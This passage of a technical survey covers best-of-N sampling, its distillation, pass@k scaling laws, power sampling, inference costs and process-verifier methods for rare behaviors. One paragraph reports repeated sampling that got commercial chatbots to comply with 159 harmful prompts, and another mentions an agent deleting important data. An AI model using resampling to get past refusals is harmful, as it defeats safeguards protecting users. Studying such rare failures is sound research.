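A more direct way to replace selection is to train the model to imitate best-of-N in a single draw. Amini and colleagues did this for movie reviews with a method they call variational best-of-N. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) presents a similar method developed at Google DeepMind.

Both methods start from the best-of-N distribution. Ignoring duplicates, this distribution multiplies the base probability of a response by $N u^{N-1}$, where $u$ is the share of base-model responses that score lower. With N = 100, a response that scores higher than 99% of the others becomes 37 times as likely, while a response with a median score almost never appears. The trained model should reproduce these probabilities.

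To use the formula, the developer needs $u$ for each response in training. Amini and colleagues estimated it by drawing responses from the base model for every training prompt, scoring them, and counting how many scored lower than the training response. With 250 draws per prompt, a statistical test could not distinguish the estimates from those based on 600 draws for any of 5,000 prompts. Even 32 draws, which took ten minutes on a single GPU, gave competitive results. The developer only has to do this once and can reuse the estimates in every later training run.

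The loss is the KL divergence of the trained model from the best-of-N distribution. Amini and colleagues show that it can be reduced by maximizing a simpler quantity,

$$(N-1)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln u(y)\right] - D(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi$ is the base model, and the average is over responses that $\pi_\theta$ writes. This is KL-constrained reinforcement learning with an unusual reward, the logarithm of a response's rank. N sets how strongly the reward counts against the pull toward the base model.

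The direction of the KL divergence affects what the model learns. Amini and colleagues' version penalizes the model for writing responses that best-of-N would rarely return, but penalizes it little for dropping some of the good ones. Minimizing the reverse direction amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on the winners of best-of-N, which trains the model to cover all of them and can spread its probability too widely. Amini and colleagues tried this fine-tuning alone and got a poor tradeoff between reward and divergence. Sessa and colleagues minimize a weighted average of the two directions, called the Jeffreys divergence. In a test on news summaries with N = 8, equal weights reduced both divergences, while training on one direction alone did not.

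The distilled copy takes N times less compute to run than best-of-N sampling, but it does not fully match the results. When Amini and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, with N = 100, true best-of-N ranked first overall and the distilled model second, as with movie reviews. For one post printed in full, the original model's summary scored 3.08, a summary from standard KL-constrained reinforcement learning 4.59, the distilled model's 6.79, and the best-of-100 summary 9.18. In this single example, distillation kept about 60% of the gain from selection. Users with enough compute for 100 draws would still get better summaries by sampling.

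A distilled model is also limited by the procedure it copies. By the $Np$ bound, best-of-100 returns a one-in-a-million behavior at most once in 10,000 queries, and a perfect copy does no better. A user who wants that behavior still needs about 10,000 draws from the distilled model, compared with a million from the base model.

The estimate of $u$ limits how far raising N can help, even though N is only a number in the loss and could be set to a million without further draws. A response that beats all 200 sampled responses gets the estimate 1, whether it belongs to the best 0.1% or the best millionth, so the loss does not distinguish between them. Sessa and colleagues point out that errors in the estimated ranks matter more as N grows.

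One way to approximate best-of-N for a large N is to repeat the distillation with a small N. The best of two draws from a best-of-2 distribution is distributed like the best of four draws from the original, so $k$ rounds of perfect distillation reproduce best-of-$2^k$. Twenty rounds would correspond to about a million draws, although each round compares only two draws per prompt. In a summarization test, reward leveled off when N was fixed, sooner for smaller N, but kept rising when the distillation was repeated. Google DeepMind used a refined form of this method to train several of its open models, including Gemma 1.1.

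Repeated distillation is the best technical argument for the view, because the effective N grows exponentially while the sampling per round stays constant. But it depends on a verifier that can rank misses. A score for how positive a movie review is can do this, so nearly every pair of draws indicates which way to adjust the model. A verifier that only accepts or rejects proofs can't rank two misses, so a pair is informative only when it contains a hit. For a one-in-a-million behavior, that initially happens in about two pairs per million.

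### Fine-tuning and best-of-N on bit strings

Distillation assumes that a verifier is already available. In practice, developers often have to learn the verifier from data, and they could use a similar amount of data to fine-tune the model instead. In *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, presented at the AISTATS 2026 conference, Somerstep, Raman and colleagues (2025) work out which is the better use of $n$ examples for a simplified language model that reads and writes strings of zeros and ones.

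In this setting, a rule $f$ looks at the string so far and outputs the next bit. Applying it H times produces a response of H bits. An unknown target rule defines the correct response to each prompt, and the learner chooses from a fixed class of candidate rules. A fine-tuning example consists of a prompt and a perfect response, and the learner picks the rule that makes the fewest errors predicting each next bit. A best-of-N example consists of a prompt, a response from the base model, and a label that says whether the response is correct. Here the learner picks the rule whose judgments best match the labels, then uses it as the verifier. The analysis covers two standards of correctness. One requires the whole response to match the target's, and the other requires only the last bit to match, as when a grader checks only the final answer to a math problem.

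They assume that for every prompt the base model is correct with probability at least $\alpha$, which is a lower bound on the base probability $p$. Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the class of rules, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If the target is in the class and only the last bit counts, the error rates are at most of the order

$$\frac{d \ln H}{n} \;\text{ for fine-tuning} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{d\, H \ln n}{\alpha\, n} \;\text{ for best-of-}N,$$

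where the second expression uses the approximation $-\ln(1-\alpha) \approx \alpha$ for small $\alpha$. Going from 10-bit to 1,000-bit responses triples the bound for fine-tuning but multiplies the one for best-of-N by 100.

Fine-tuning has this advantage because its examples show every intermediate step. Each example gives the correct string before each bit, so the learner can check a candidate rule at all H positions. With a label on only the last bit, the learner has to compute a candidate rule's output from the rule's own intermediate bits. Those bits can form any of a huge number of strings, and many more rules remain consistent with the data. Somerstep and colleagues prove that the linear dependence on H can be unavoidable. In some cases, even with a base model that is right half the time, best-of-N with fewer than $dH/2$ examples has an error of at least 1/256, with probability at least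 1/16, for any number of draws. If the labels judge the whole response, the number of examples best-of-N needs also grows only logarithmically with length.

The base probability $\alpha$ appears only in the bound for best-of-N. Both the number of labeled examples needed for a given error and the number of draws per query grow roughly as $1/\alpha$. The number of draws per query is set to about $\ln n/\alpha$, where $n$ is the number of labeled examples. With 10,000 examples and $\alpha = 10^{-4}$, each query needs about 92,000 draws.

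Best-of-N can outperform fine-tuning when the assumptions behind fine-tuning fail. In one construction, the class contains only two rules, and the target is neither of them. One rule always gets the last bit right despite earlier errors, but fine-tuning always picks the other, which always gets the last bit wrong. This can happen because fine-tuning tests each rule on correct partial responses, whereas in use the rule has to continue from its own mistakes. Best-of-N still achieves a positive success rate in such cases if some candidate verifier is accurate enough. This condition is demanding for a rare behavior, because the guarantee is informative only if the verifier's error rate is below about $\alpha$.

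Best-of-N can also outperform fine-tuning when the model class contains the target but the example responses reach the correct last bit by different steps. For some finite classes, fine-tuning then needs a number of examples proportional to the response length H, while the guarantee for best-of-N does not depend on length. Somerstep and colleagues suggest that a similar effect may explain why Cobbe and colleagues found a trained verifier more effective than fine-tuning on grade-school math. They expect fine-tuning to improve relative to best-of-N as models become more expressive, especially for long responses.

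The theorems thus support training for long, learnable tasks, but they don't count the work of obtaining the perfect examples used for fine-tuning. If those examples had to come from the base model, collecting $n$ of them would take up to $n/\alpha$ draws, so the computation needed for fine-tuning would also depend on the base probability.

### The price of exchangeable objectives

Each training run trains in only one target behavior, so the break-even point of 100 uses applies to each target separately. Suppose a user has 1,000 different targets, each with a base probability of $10^{-4}$, and needs each one 50 times. At a million generations per training run, training takes about a billion generations in total and sampling takes half a billion.

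Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive* argues that this kind of flexibility generally takes a lot of computation. The title refers to the orthogonality thesis, the claim in AI safety that an agent of any intelligence could pursue almost any goal. Millidge considers an agent with three separate parts: a world model that predicts the consequences of actions, a reward function that ranks them, and a planner that searches for the best plan. The reward function can be replaced without changing the other parts, but the agent has to plan from scratch at every step, which takes an enormous amount of computation. Learning a policy avoids this by building the reward into the weights. An agent trained purely on reward can also learn only the facts about the world that affect its reward, which reduces the computation further but makes the agent even less useful for anything else.

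By this argument, a fully flexible system must keep information that is irrelevant to its current goal and forgo shortcuts that work only for that goal. Millidge therefore sees fully exchangeable goals as one end of a tradeoff, and neither the default nor the ideal. Best-of-N with a replaceable verifier is near that end, and its disadvantage is that a rare behavior takes 1/p draws per use.

Several readers objected to the framing. One replied that the orthogonality thesis is only about whether intelligence and goals can be separated in principle. Flexible agents could need a lot of resources and still be possible, so that need would not be evidence against the thesis. Millidge had meant only agents that can switch goals while running, and had distinguished this from building an agent for any chosen goal. After another reader complained that this distinction was in a footnote, Millidge moved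 it into the main text and suggested "well factoredness" as a possibly better name.

The reply is right about the weak form of the thesis, but the strong form does concern efficiency. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* states the strong form as the claim that an agent pursuing a goal need not be any more complicated or inefficient than the goal itself requires. This does not contradict Millidge, because it compares agents that each have one fixed goal, and Arbital explicitly allows that a particular design may suit some goals better than others. A specialized policy for each goal could be efficient even if a single system that switches among all the goals is not. The dispute is therefore mostly about terminology and does not undermine the argument about efficiency.

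The number of draws this flexibility requires depends on the goals. Another comment under Millidge's post suggests that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current chatbots, have a limited kind of orthogonality, meaning they are good at pursuing any goal that is plausible under their training distribution. If one in ten of the base model's samples is a hit for such goals, a user can switch freely among verifiers and need only about ten draws per query.

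## The view that most useful behaviors are common enough to sample

Many researchers accept that producing a behavior with probability p takes 1/p samples on average, but still expect sampling to work because they think p is large enough for most things people want from a good model. On this view, the exponential limit is real but usually doesn't matter in practice. No theorem establishes how common useful behaviors are, so the argument relies mainly on measurements.

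### Small numbers of draws in early systems

An early example is WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answers questions using a web browser. In its 2022 post, OpenAI reported that best-of-64 outperformed the version trained with reinforcement learning, and that even best-of-4 significantly boosted human preferences. OpenAI suggested that best-of-64 may have won partly because the model could visit many more websites in 64 attempts than in one. The extra browsing benefits the user, but it makes the result weaker evidence that good answers were common.

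Beirami and colleagues found that fewer than 1,000 draws give very good tradeoffs between win rate and KL divergence. Few draws are enough because a target such as "better than 90% of what the model writes" has a base probability of 0.1 by definition, whatever the type or length of the response. Rejection sampling that accepts only the top fraction $w$ of responses has a win rate of $1 - w/2$ and takes $1/w$ draws on average. Accepting the top 10% gives a win rate of 95% with an average of 10 draws, and accepting the top 2% gives 99% with an average of 50. Best-of-N needs 19 draws for a win rate of 95%, but it stays slightly closer to the base model, with a KL divergence of 2.0 nats instead of 2.3.

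A user who only wants something better than the model's usual output needs only a few samples. That may not be enough to meet a fixed standard, such as producing a proof that a proof checker accepts, so someone has to measure how often the model meets it.

### Large Language Monkeys

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, made these measurements on a large scale and presented repeated sampling as a way to improve a model by using more computation, much as developers do in training. They used two sets of math word problems (GSM8K and the harder MATH), math problems for the proof checker Lean, competitive programming problems (CodeContests), and real bug reports from software projects (SWE-bench Lite). They drew up to 10,000 responses per problem on the first four sets and made 250 attempts per problem on SWE-bench Lite, where each attempt was a whole session of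 navigating and editing a code repository.

| Model and benchmark | One draw | Many draws |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 draws) |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 draws) |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 draws) |

The percentages are pass@k, which Brown and colleagues call coverage. The best system at the time solved 43% of SWE-bench Lite in a single attempt, so a much weaker model overtook it with repeated attempts. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for a total of $10.80, while one attempt per issue solved 24% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the same price per attempt, all 250 attempts on an issue would have cost $1.80.

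Whether a smaller model with more draws outperforms a larger one for the same amount of computation depends on the task. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved more math problems than the 70-billion-parameter version, but the larger model almost always did better on CodeContests.

Lucky guesses may inflate the figure for Pythia-160M. Any response to a word problem counts as a hit if its final answer is right, so a model that guesses this answer once in a thousand attempts will almost certainly score a hit in 10,000. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's correct GSM8K responses and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them. Of the 15 responses to problems this model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 had sound reasoning, and three of the other four were to a problem whose official answer was wrong. But Llama-3-8B-Instruct is a far stronger model than Pythia-160M, and the GSM8K problems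 were easier. The gains from repeated sampling also depend on a verifier that can find the hits, since majority voting and reward models stopped improving at around 100 draws.

For most models and tasks, pass@k roughly followed the curve

$$\text{pass@}k \approx e^{a k^{b}},$$

with $a$ and $b$ fitted to each case and both negative when pass@k rises toward 100%. Models from the same family had curves of similar shape, shifted sideways. To get from one success rate to another, each of them needed about the same multiple of its previous number of draws.

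### Why the average improves slowly

On a single problem, the failure rate $(1-p)^k$ falls exponentially with the number of draws, but the average over a benchmark falls much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain this by how base probabilities vary across the benchmark's problems. In a hypothetical benchmark of two problems, one with p = 0.5 and one with p = 0.001, the second problem keeps the average failure rate high long after the first is almost always solved.

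| Draws per problem | Failure rate, easy problem | Failure rate, hard problem | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99.9% | 75% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 99.0% | 49.6% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 90.5% | 45.2% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 36.8% | 18.4% |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | 0.005% | 0.002% |

Ten draws nearly always solve the easy problem, so after that the average success rate depends on the hard one and barely changes between 10 draws and 100. As with the three Codex problems, averaging the base probabilities first is misleading, because a 25% chance on every draw would mean 94% success after ten draws instead of 50%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that this shortcut always overestimates success when problems differ in difficulty.

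With only two problems the average has a plateau in the middle. Problems at every level of difficulty smooth it into a power law. If all values of $p$ between 0 and 1 are equally common, the average failure rate after $k$ draws is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k \, dp = \frac{1}{k+1},$$

so doubling the draws roughly halves the failures. More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of problems near $p = 0$ behaves like $C p^{b-1}$, the failure rate for large $k$ is about $C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. (Here $b$ is positive.) Under mild conditions the converse also holds, so a power law in the average implies this kind of density near zero. With $b = 1$, ten times as many draws remove 90% of the failures. With $b = 0.3$ they remove only half, and removing 90% takes about 2,000 times as many draws.

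Schaeffer and colleagues checked this against Brown and colleagues' records for Pythia models on 128 MATH problems. Failures fell exponentially on each problem, and the single-draw success rates had the predicted tail of very small values. They found the same pattern in repeated attempts to make commercial chatbots comply with 159 harmful prompts, except with Llama 3 8B, whose average failure rate fell faster than any power law. It complied with every prompt within the sampling budget, so there was no tail of very hard prompts to slow the fall in its average failure rate.

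A pass@k curve thus roughly shows how base probabilities are distributed across problems, because the problems still unsolved after $k$ draws are mostly those with $p$ below about $1/k$. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 82.9% of the MATH problems with 100 draws and 98.4%, or 126 of 128, with 10,000. Nearly all of these problems therefore had a base probability of at least about one in 10,000. This is good evidence for the view in competition math, but weaker evidence about what users ask for in general, since benchmark problems have known solutions and often resemble training text.

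Extending such curves beyond the measured range is risky. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a distribution to the single-draw success rates and, on synthetic data, recovered the exponent $b$ with two to four orders of magnitude less sampling than ordinary curve fitting. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) argues that such forecasts depend on the assumed shape of the distribution. With $n$ draws per problem, the data determine only $n$ averages of the distribution (the means of $p$, $p^2$ and so on up to $p^n$), however many problems the benchmark contains. Suppose a model gets one draw per problem and succeeds on half the problems. Its pass@2 is 75% if it has a 50% chance on every problem, but only 50% if it always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest.

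The tail matters less to someone with many interchangeable tasks. If $b$ is below 1, the average number of draws needed to solve a problem is infinite, because a few very hard problems dominate the average. According to *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), the number of problems solved then grows more slowly than the budget if the user keeps sampling each problem until it is solved, but in proportion to the budget if the user moves on to fresh problems. Moving on suits a company clearing a backlog of bug reports, but it doesn't help someone who needs the answer to one particular hard problem.

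### Power sampling

All of these results rely on a verifier. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, claim that a base model can do much better even without one. Their method, power sampling, draws from a sharpened version of the base distribution,

$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)^\alpha}.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives back the base model. With $\alpha = 4$, the value Karan and Du use, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

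Sharpening the probabilities of whole responses differs from lowering a model's temperature, which sharpens the probabilities of each token separately. Suppose a model begins with token A 44% of the time and then always continues the same way. Otherwise it begins with B and picks one of two equally likely continuations, so each B response has a probability of 28%. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses and rescaling them raises the A response to 55%. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of each token instead favors B at the first step, since B starts at 56%, and the A response falls to 38% even though it is the most likely response. Karan and Du argue that reasoning often goes wrong in this way, when a promising first step leads only to unlikely continuations.

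Computing the sum in the formula would require going through every possible response, so the method samples approximately, using the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard technique for sampling from a distribution known only up to a constant. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The algorithm then picks a random position in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything from there to the end of the block. It scores both versions under the sharpened distribution, correcting for how likely the model is to propose each one. It always accepts a rewrite that scores better and sometimes accepts one that scores worse. After ten steps, it moves on to the next block.

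Karan and Du compared the results with those of reinforcement learning on the MATH training problems. These are the percentages of tasks that Qwen2.5-Math-7B got right when it gave one final answer per task.

| Method | MATH500 (math) | HumanEval (code) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
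| Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling comes close to the model trained with reinforcement learning on math and science and beats it on code, which was not part of the training. Most of the gain over the base model can be had by lowering the temperature, which takes no extra compute. The largest margin over reinforcement learning, 59.8 points on HumanEval with the model Phi-3.5-mini, is due more to the training than to the sampling, because training on math had lowered that model's coding score.

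On MATH500 the method generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as an ordinary response. Karan and Du acknowledge that algorithms of this type can need exponentially many steps, especially for long sequences, and they work in blocks to reduce that risk. Later papers refine the method. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) uses the model's uncertainty to guide the sampling, and *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examines how much accuracy is lost by keeping $\alpha$ fixed.

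The results support the view for behaviors the base model already shows fairly often. They do not carry over to rare ones, because sharpening favors responses that are already likely under the model. If a correct response is a tenth as likely as a common wrong one, sharpening with $\alpha = 4$ makes the correct response one ten-thousandth as likely as the wrong one.

### What cheaper inference buys

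Sampling also gets cheaper over time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that paying on every use may not remain a burden, because the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of math, science and games has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

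If the price of a draw fell at this rate, a user who can afford 10,000 draws per query today could afford 130,000 next year and 3.7 billion in five years. The rarest behavior the user could expect to sample would become 13 times rarer each year, which adds ln 13, or about 2.6 nats, to the reachable ln(1/p). But a behavior's probability falls exponentially with the number of steps it requires, so the longest behavior within reach would grow only linearly. If the model gets each required step right 10% of the time, each year would add about one step. At 90%, each year would add 24 steps, and going from 100 steps to 1,000 on the same budget would take 37 years.

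The price of a draw from a fixed model falls much more slowly than this. Epoch AI's measure switches to a new model whenever a cheaper one reaches the same score, so it mixes cheaper sampling with better models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) separates the two using list prices from January 2025 to July 2026. The price per token of the same model fell by only 0.07 nats a year. The quality-adjusted price fell by 0.51 nats a year, entirely because more capable models entered the market. This is well below Epoch AI's figure, partly because Zhu's index covers the whole range of quality instead of following the cheapest model at each score. At 0.07 nats a year, the price takes 33 years to fall enough to offset one more step with a 10% success rate.

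Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They attribute about a threefold yearly fall to algorithmic progress, in which they include better training data, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. Over the same period, the cost of running the most capable models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, so a user who always samples from them may be able to afford fewer draws each year.

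Better models can help far more than cheaper draws because they raise $p$ itself. In the earlier 100-step example, raising reliability from 90% to 99% per step cuts the average number of draws needed for a success from about 38,000 to fewer than three. Falling prices alone would take nearly four years at Epoch AI's rate to save as much. The improvement comes from training, but someone else has paid for that, and the user still only samples.

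Cheaper generation also does not reduce the cost of checking. If generating a sample and checking it cost one cent each, making generation 13 times cheaper cuts the total from 2 cents to 1.08 cents, so the same budget reaches behaviors only about 0.6 nats rarer.

### Behaviors the model almost never produces

Brown and colleagues point out that with unlimited samples, any model that gives every sequence some probability would eventually solve every problem. But in their own experiments, none of the eight Pythia models solved a single CodeContests problem in 10,000 draws per problem, which they tentatively attribute to a lack of code in the training data. According to *When More Sampling Hurts*, pass@k approaches 1 minus the share of problems with $p = 0$ as the number of draws grows, a shortfall that "no sampling budget repairs".

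A probability can have this effect without being exactly zero. A model that has learned nothing about code might pick each token of a 200-token program at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. Even if $10^{40}$ different programs would pass the tests, the model's base probability of passing is about $10^{-900}$. With a budget that buys 10,000 draws today and prices falling 13-fold every year, a user could expect the first passing program in about 800 years.

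## The view that checking partial responses removes the exponential cost

The 800-year wait for a passing program assumes that the verifier checks only finished programs. If another verifier could determine, after every token, whether some continuation still leads to a program that passes the tests, the system could redraw each token until this verifier accepts it. Even a model that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would then need at most 50,000 draws per token on average, or 10 million draws for the 200-token program. That is as many tokens as 50,000 complete programs contain, whereas sampling whole programs would take about $10^{900}$ of them.

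On this view, selection takes about 1/p samples because the system judges only finished responses. The $Np$ bound covers only selection among complete responses, so it does not rule out methods that need less computation. A process verifier, which scores unfinished responses, lets the system abandon a bad attempt early and keep the good part of it. Such a verifier is hard to obtain. In the example, it would have to supply all the knowledge of programming that the model lacks.

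### A sum in place of a product

The proof in the earlier example requires ten particular steps, and the model gets each one right with probability 0.1. If the verifier checks only finished proofs, the model needs ten billion attempts on average to produce a correct one. With a reliable check after each step, the model redraws a failed step and keeps the steps before it. Each step then takes 10 draws on average, so the whole proof takes an average of 100 step draws, about as much text as ten complete attempts.

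In general, $L$ required steps of probability $q$ take $q^{-L}$ complete responses without intermediate checks, but only $L/q$ step draws with them.

| Required steps | Chance of getting each step right | Complete responses, checked at the end | Step draws, checked after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10 billion | 100 |
| 100 | 90% | 38,000 | 111 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 23,000 | 1,010 |
| 1,000 | 90% | more than $10^{45}$ | 1,111 |

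The check in this calculation has to recognize steps that lead to the theorem, which is harder than recognizing valid steps. A proof checker can confirm that a line follows from the lines above it, but many valid lines don't help prove the theorem.

Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, prove a simple version of this result. Their process verifier accepts a partial string if and only if it can be completed into an acceptable string. Tokenwise rejection sampling draws one token at a time and redraws it until the process verifier accepts. Suppose the model generates $D$ random bits and the only acceptable string is all zeros. On average, ordinary rejection sampling then takes $2^D \cdot D$ calls to the model, while tokenwise rejection sampling takes $2D$. For 20 bits, that is about 21 million calls compared with 40.

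Tokenwise rejection produces hits, but in different proportions from the base model. Suppose the model writes three random bits and every string except 111 is acceptable. Among the base model's hits, each of the seven acceptable strings has probability 1/7. Under tokenwise rejection, the process verifier accepts any first two bits, because a zero can still follow. It rejects a one only after 11, so the last bit there must be zero. The string 110 therefore has probability 1/4, and each of the others has probability 1/8. This difference matters to someone who wants a representative sample of the model's proofs rather than a single proof.

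Knowing which strings are acceptable may also not be enough. In another construction by Botta and colleagues, the model writes $D-1$ random bits and then a final bit that makes the number of ones odd, except after one secret sequence, where it makes the number even. The task is to produce a string that has an even number of ones and that the model could have written. Botta and colleagues prove that any algorithm without a process verifier needs at least $2^{D-1}$ calls on average. Their kind of process verifier would not help, because every partial string has some continuation with an even number of ones. A useful verifier would have to accept a partial string only if the model could continue it to a string with an even number of ones. It would then reject the first bit that departs from the secret sequence, and the task would take about two draws per bit.

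### Coverage per step

In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) express the reduction in sampling by comparing two kinds of coverage. Sequence-level coverage is the largest factor by which the target distribution raises the probability of any complete response relative to the base model. This factor is 1/p when the target is the base model restricted to hits. Action-level coverage is the same factor for any single step, given the steps before it, where a step can be one token or a longer chunk of text.

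Without a process verifier, the computation grows with sequence-level coverage, but with a perfect one it grows with action-level coverage times the number of steps, $H$. Action-level coverage is never larger than sequence-level coverage and can be much smaller, because a target that at most doubles the probability of each step can raise the probability of a complete response by a factor of $2^H$. In the ten-step proof, sequence-level coverage is $10^{10}$ and action-level coverage is 10.

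Partial checks therefore help most when the rarity of a behavior is spread over many steps. Suppose a model opens its answer with an unusual idea one time in a billion and then always carries it through. Both coverage figures are a billion, and checking after the first paragraph saves only the text that would have followed. If the rare step is a single token, the system can avoid repeated sampling by scoring every token in the vocabulary, but it can't do the same for opening ideas because nobody can list them all.

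*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyzes a case in which the rarity is spread evenly across the text. The base model draws every symbol independently, and the reward of a text is the average reward of its symbols. When best-of-N chooses among whole texts, the number of draws needed for a given improvement grows exponentially with length, but when it chooses each symbol separately, the number of draws per symbol does not depend on length. The earlier example of a text in which at least 90% of sentences are short fits this description. For a hundred sentences, whole-text sampling needs about 65 million billion draws. Best-of-4 applied to each sentence takes 400 sentence draws and makes about 94% of the chosen sentences short on average. This requires a verifier call for every candidate sentence, which can be prohibitive if the verifier is a large model. Real language models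 do not draw their sentences independently, and few rewards are simple averages, as the paper acknowledges.

### How a value function guides sampling exactly

The ideal process verifier is the value function, which gives the expected final score of a partial response if the base model completes it. If the final verifier only accepts or rejects, this is the chance that the completed response will be a hit. In the ten-step proof, the value is $10^{-10}$ at the start, $10^{-7}$ after three correct steps, and zero after a wrong step.

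A sampler that knows the value function $V$ can reproduce the base model restricted to hits in a single pass. At each step, it multiplies the base model's probability for each possible next token by the value of the response with that token added, then rescales. The rescaled probability is

$$\pi(y_h \mid y_1, \dots, y_{h-1}, x)\, \frac{V(y_1, \dots, y_h)}{V(y_1, \dots, y_{h-1})},$$

because the value of a partial response is the average of the values one token later. Multiplying these probabilities along a complete response cancels every intermediate value. What remains is the base probability of the response times its final value, divided by the value of the empty response. The final value is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, and the value of the empty response is $p$. The sampler therefore returns each hit with probability $\pi(y \mid x)/p$ and never returns a miss.

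In the three-bit example, a response that begins with 0 is always a hit, and one that begins with 1 is a hit three times out of four. The guided sampler therefore starts with 0 with probability 4/7 rather than 1/2. After a 1, it adds another 1 with probability 1/3, so it produces 110 with probability 3/7 × 1/3 = 1/7, which is the correct value.

### Why the value function is hard to obtain

Computing the value function exactly is usually infeasible. One of Botta and colleagues' proofs uses a version of the knapsack problem in which the task is to select some of the given whole numbers so that they add up to a given total. Checking a finished selection takes one addition, but the problem is NP-hard, and no known method solves all large cases in reasonable time. A fast process verifier would provide such a method, because one could go through the numbers in order and use the verifier to check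 at each step whether a solution is still possible. Being able to check finished responses quickly therefore does not imply that partial responses can be checked quickly.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, show how large the direct calculation would be. The value of a partial response is a sum over all its continuations, and even GPT-2, a small model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token continuations. They also point out that the value of the empty response is $p$ itself, so anyone who can compute the value function can already measure the rare behavior.

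The practical alternative is to train a network to approximate the value function. Developers let the base model complete many partial responses, record the final scores, and train the network to predict the score from the partial response. For a rare behavior, almost every recorded score is zero. As Yang and colleagues note, ordinary sampling yields one hit per $1/p$ completions, so learning the value function is itself a rare-event problem. The usual training objective, average squared error, also barely penalizes a network that returns zero for every partial response. Such a network gives no guidance, yet its average squared error is exactly $p$, or one in a million for a one-in-a-million behavior.

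Some behaviors also give no sign before they happen. Yang and colleagues give the example of an AI agent whose commands together delete important data. A verifier can label the finished session, but sessions that come close to deleting data may look just like those that don't.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

An approximate value function can still be useful if the system keeps many partial responses at once, so that no single estimate decides the outcome. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) does this with learned approximations called twist functions. Its version of sequential Monte Carlo extends each partial response by one token and weights it by the ratio of its new twist value to its old one. It then draws a new set of the same size from these responses in proportion to their weights, which tends to copy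 promising ones and drop poor ones.

Suppose the method starts the ten-step proof with 1,000 partial proofs and a perfect check. After the first step, about 100 are correct. The method drops the other 900, copies each correct one about ten times, and samples a second step independently for each copy. After ten rounds and 10,000 sampled steps, it has about 100 correct proofs, though many share their early steps. Generating 1,000 independent proofs would take the same amount of text, but the probability that they would include a correct one is one in ten million.

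The method also estimates $p$ by multiplying the average weights from all the steps. In the example, each average is about 0.1, so the estimate is about $10^{-10}$. Zhao and colleagues show that the estimate is unbiased however poor the twists are. But poor twists make it vary widely between runs. A run that discards the ancestors of every hit gives an estimate of zero, so other runs must overestimate $p$ for the average to be correct.

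The best twist function is the value function up to a constant factor, so it is still hard to learn. Zhao and colleagues train twists contrastively, raising their values on samples from the target and lowering them on samples from the current approximation. This concentrates learning on the responses that matter, but it requires samples from the target. Kim and colleagues, who adapted the idea to discrete diffusion models, concede that drawing target samples to learn how to draw them "may appear circular", though these samples only have to be found once.

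### Multilevel splitting

Splitting methods replace the value function with a score that rises gradually toward the target behavior. Any increasing series of thresholds $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K$ divides a small probability into larger ones:

$$\Pr(s \ge L_K) = \Pr(s \ge L_1)\,\Pr(s \ge L_2 \mid s \ge L_1) \cdots \Pr(s \ge L_K \mid s \ge L_{K-1}).$$

A probability of $10^{-9}$ can be the product of nine factors of 0.1, and a thousand samples are enough to estimate each factor quite well. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe an adaptive form of this method. It sets each threshold according to the scores of the current samples, discards the samples that score below it, copies the rest, and changes the copies at random while keeping them above the threshold. They apply it to the internal activations of small models, not to text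 generation, and estimate probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ that a model ranks a given token first.

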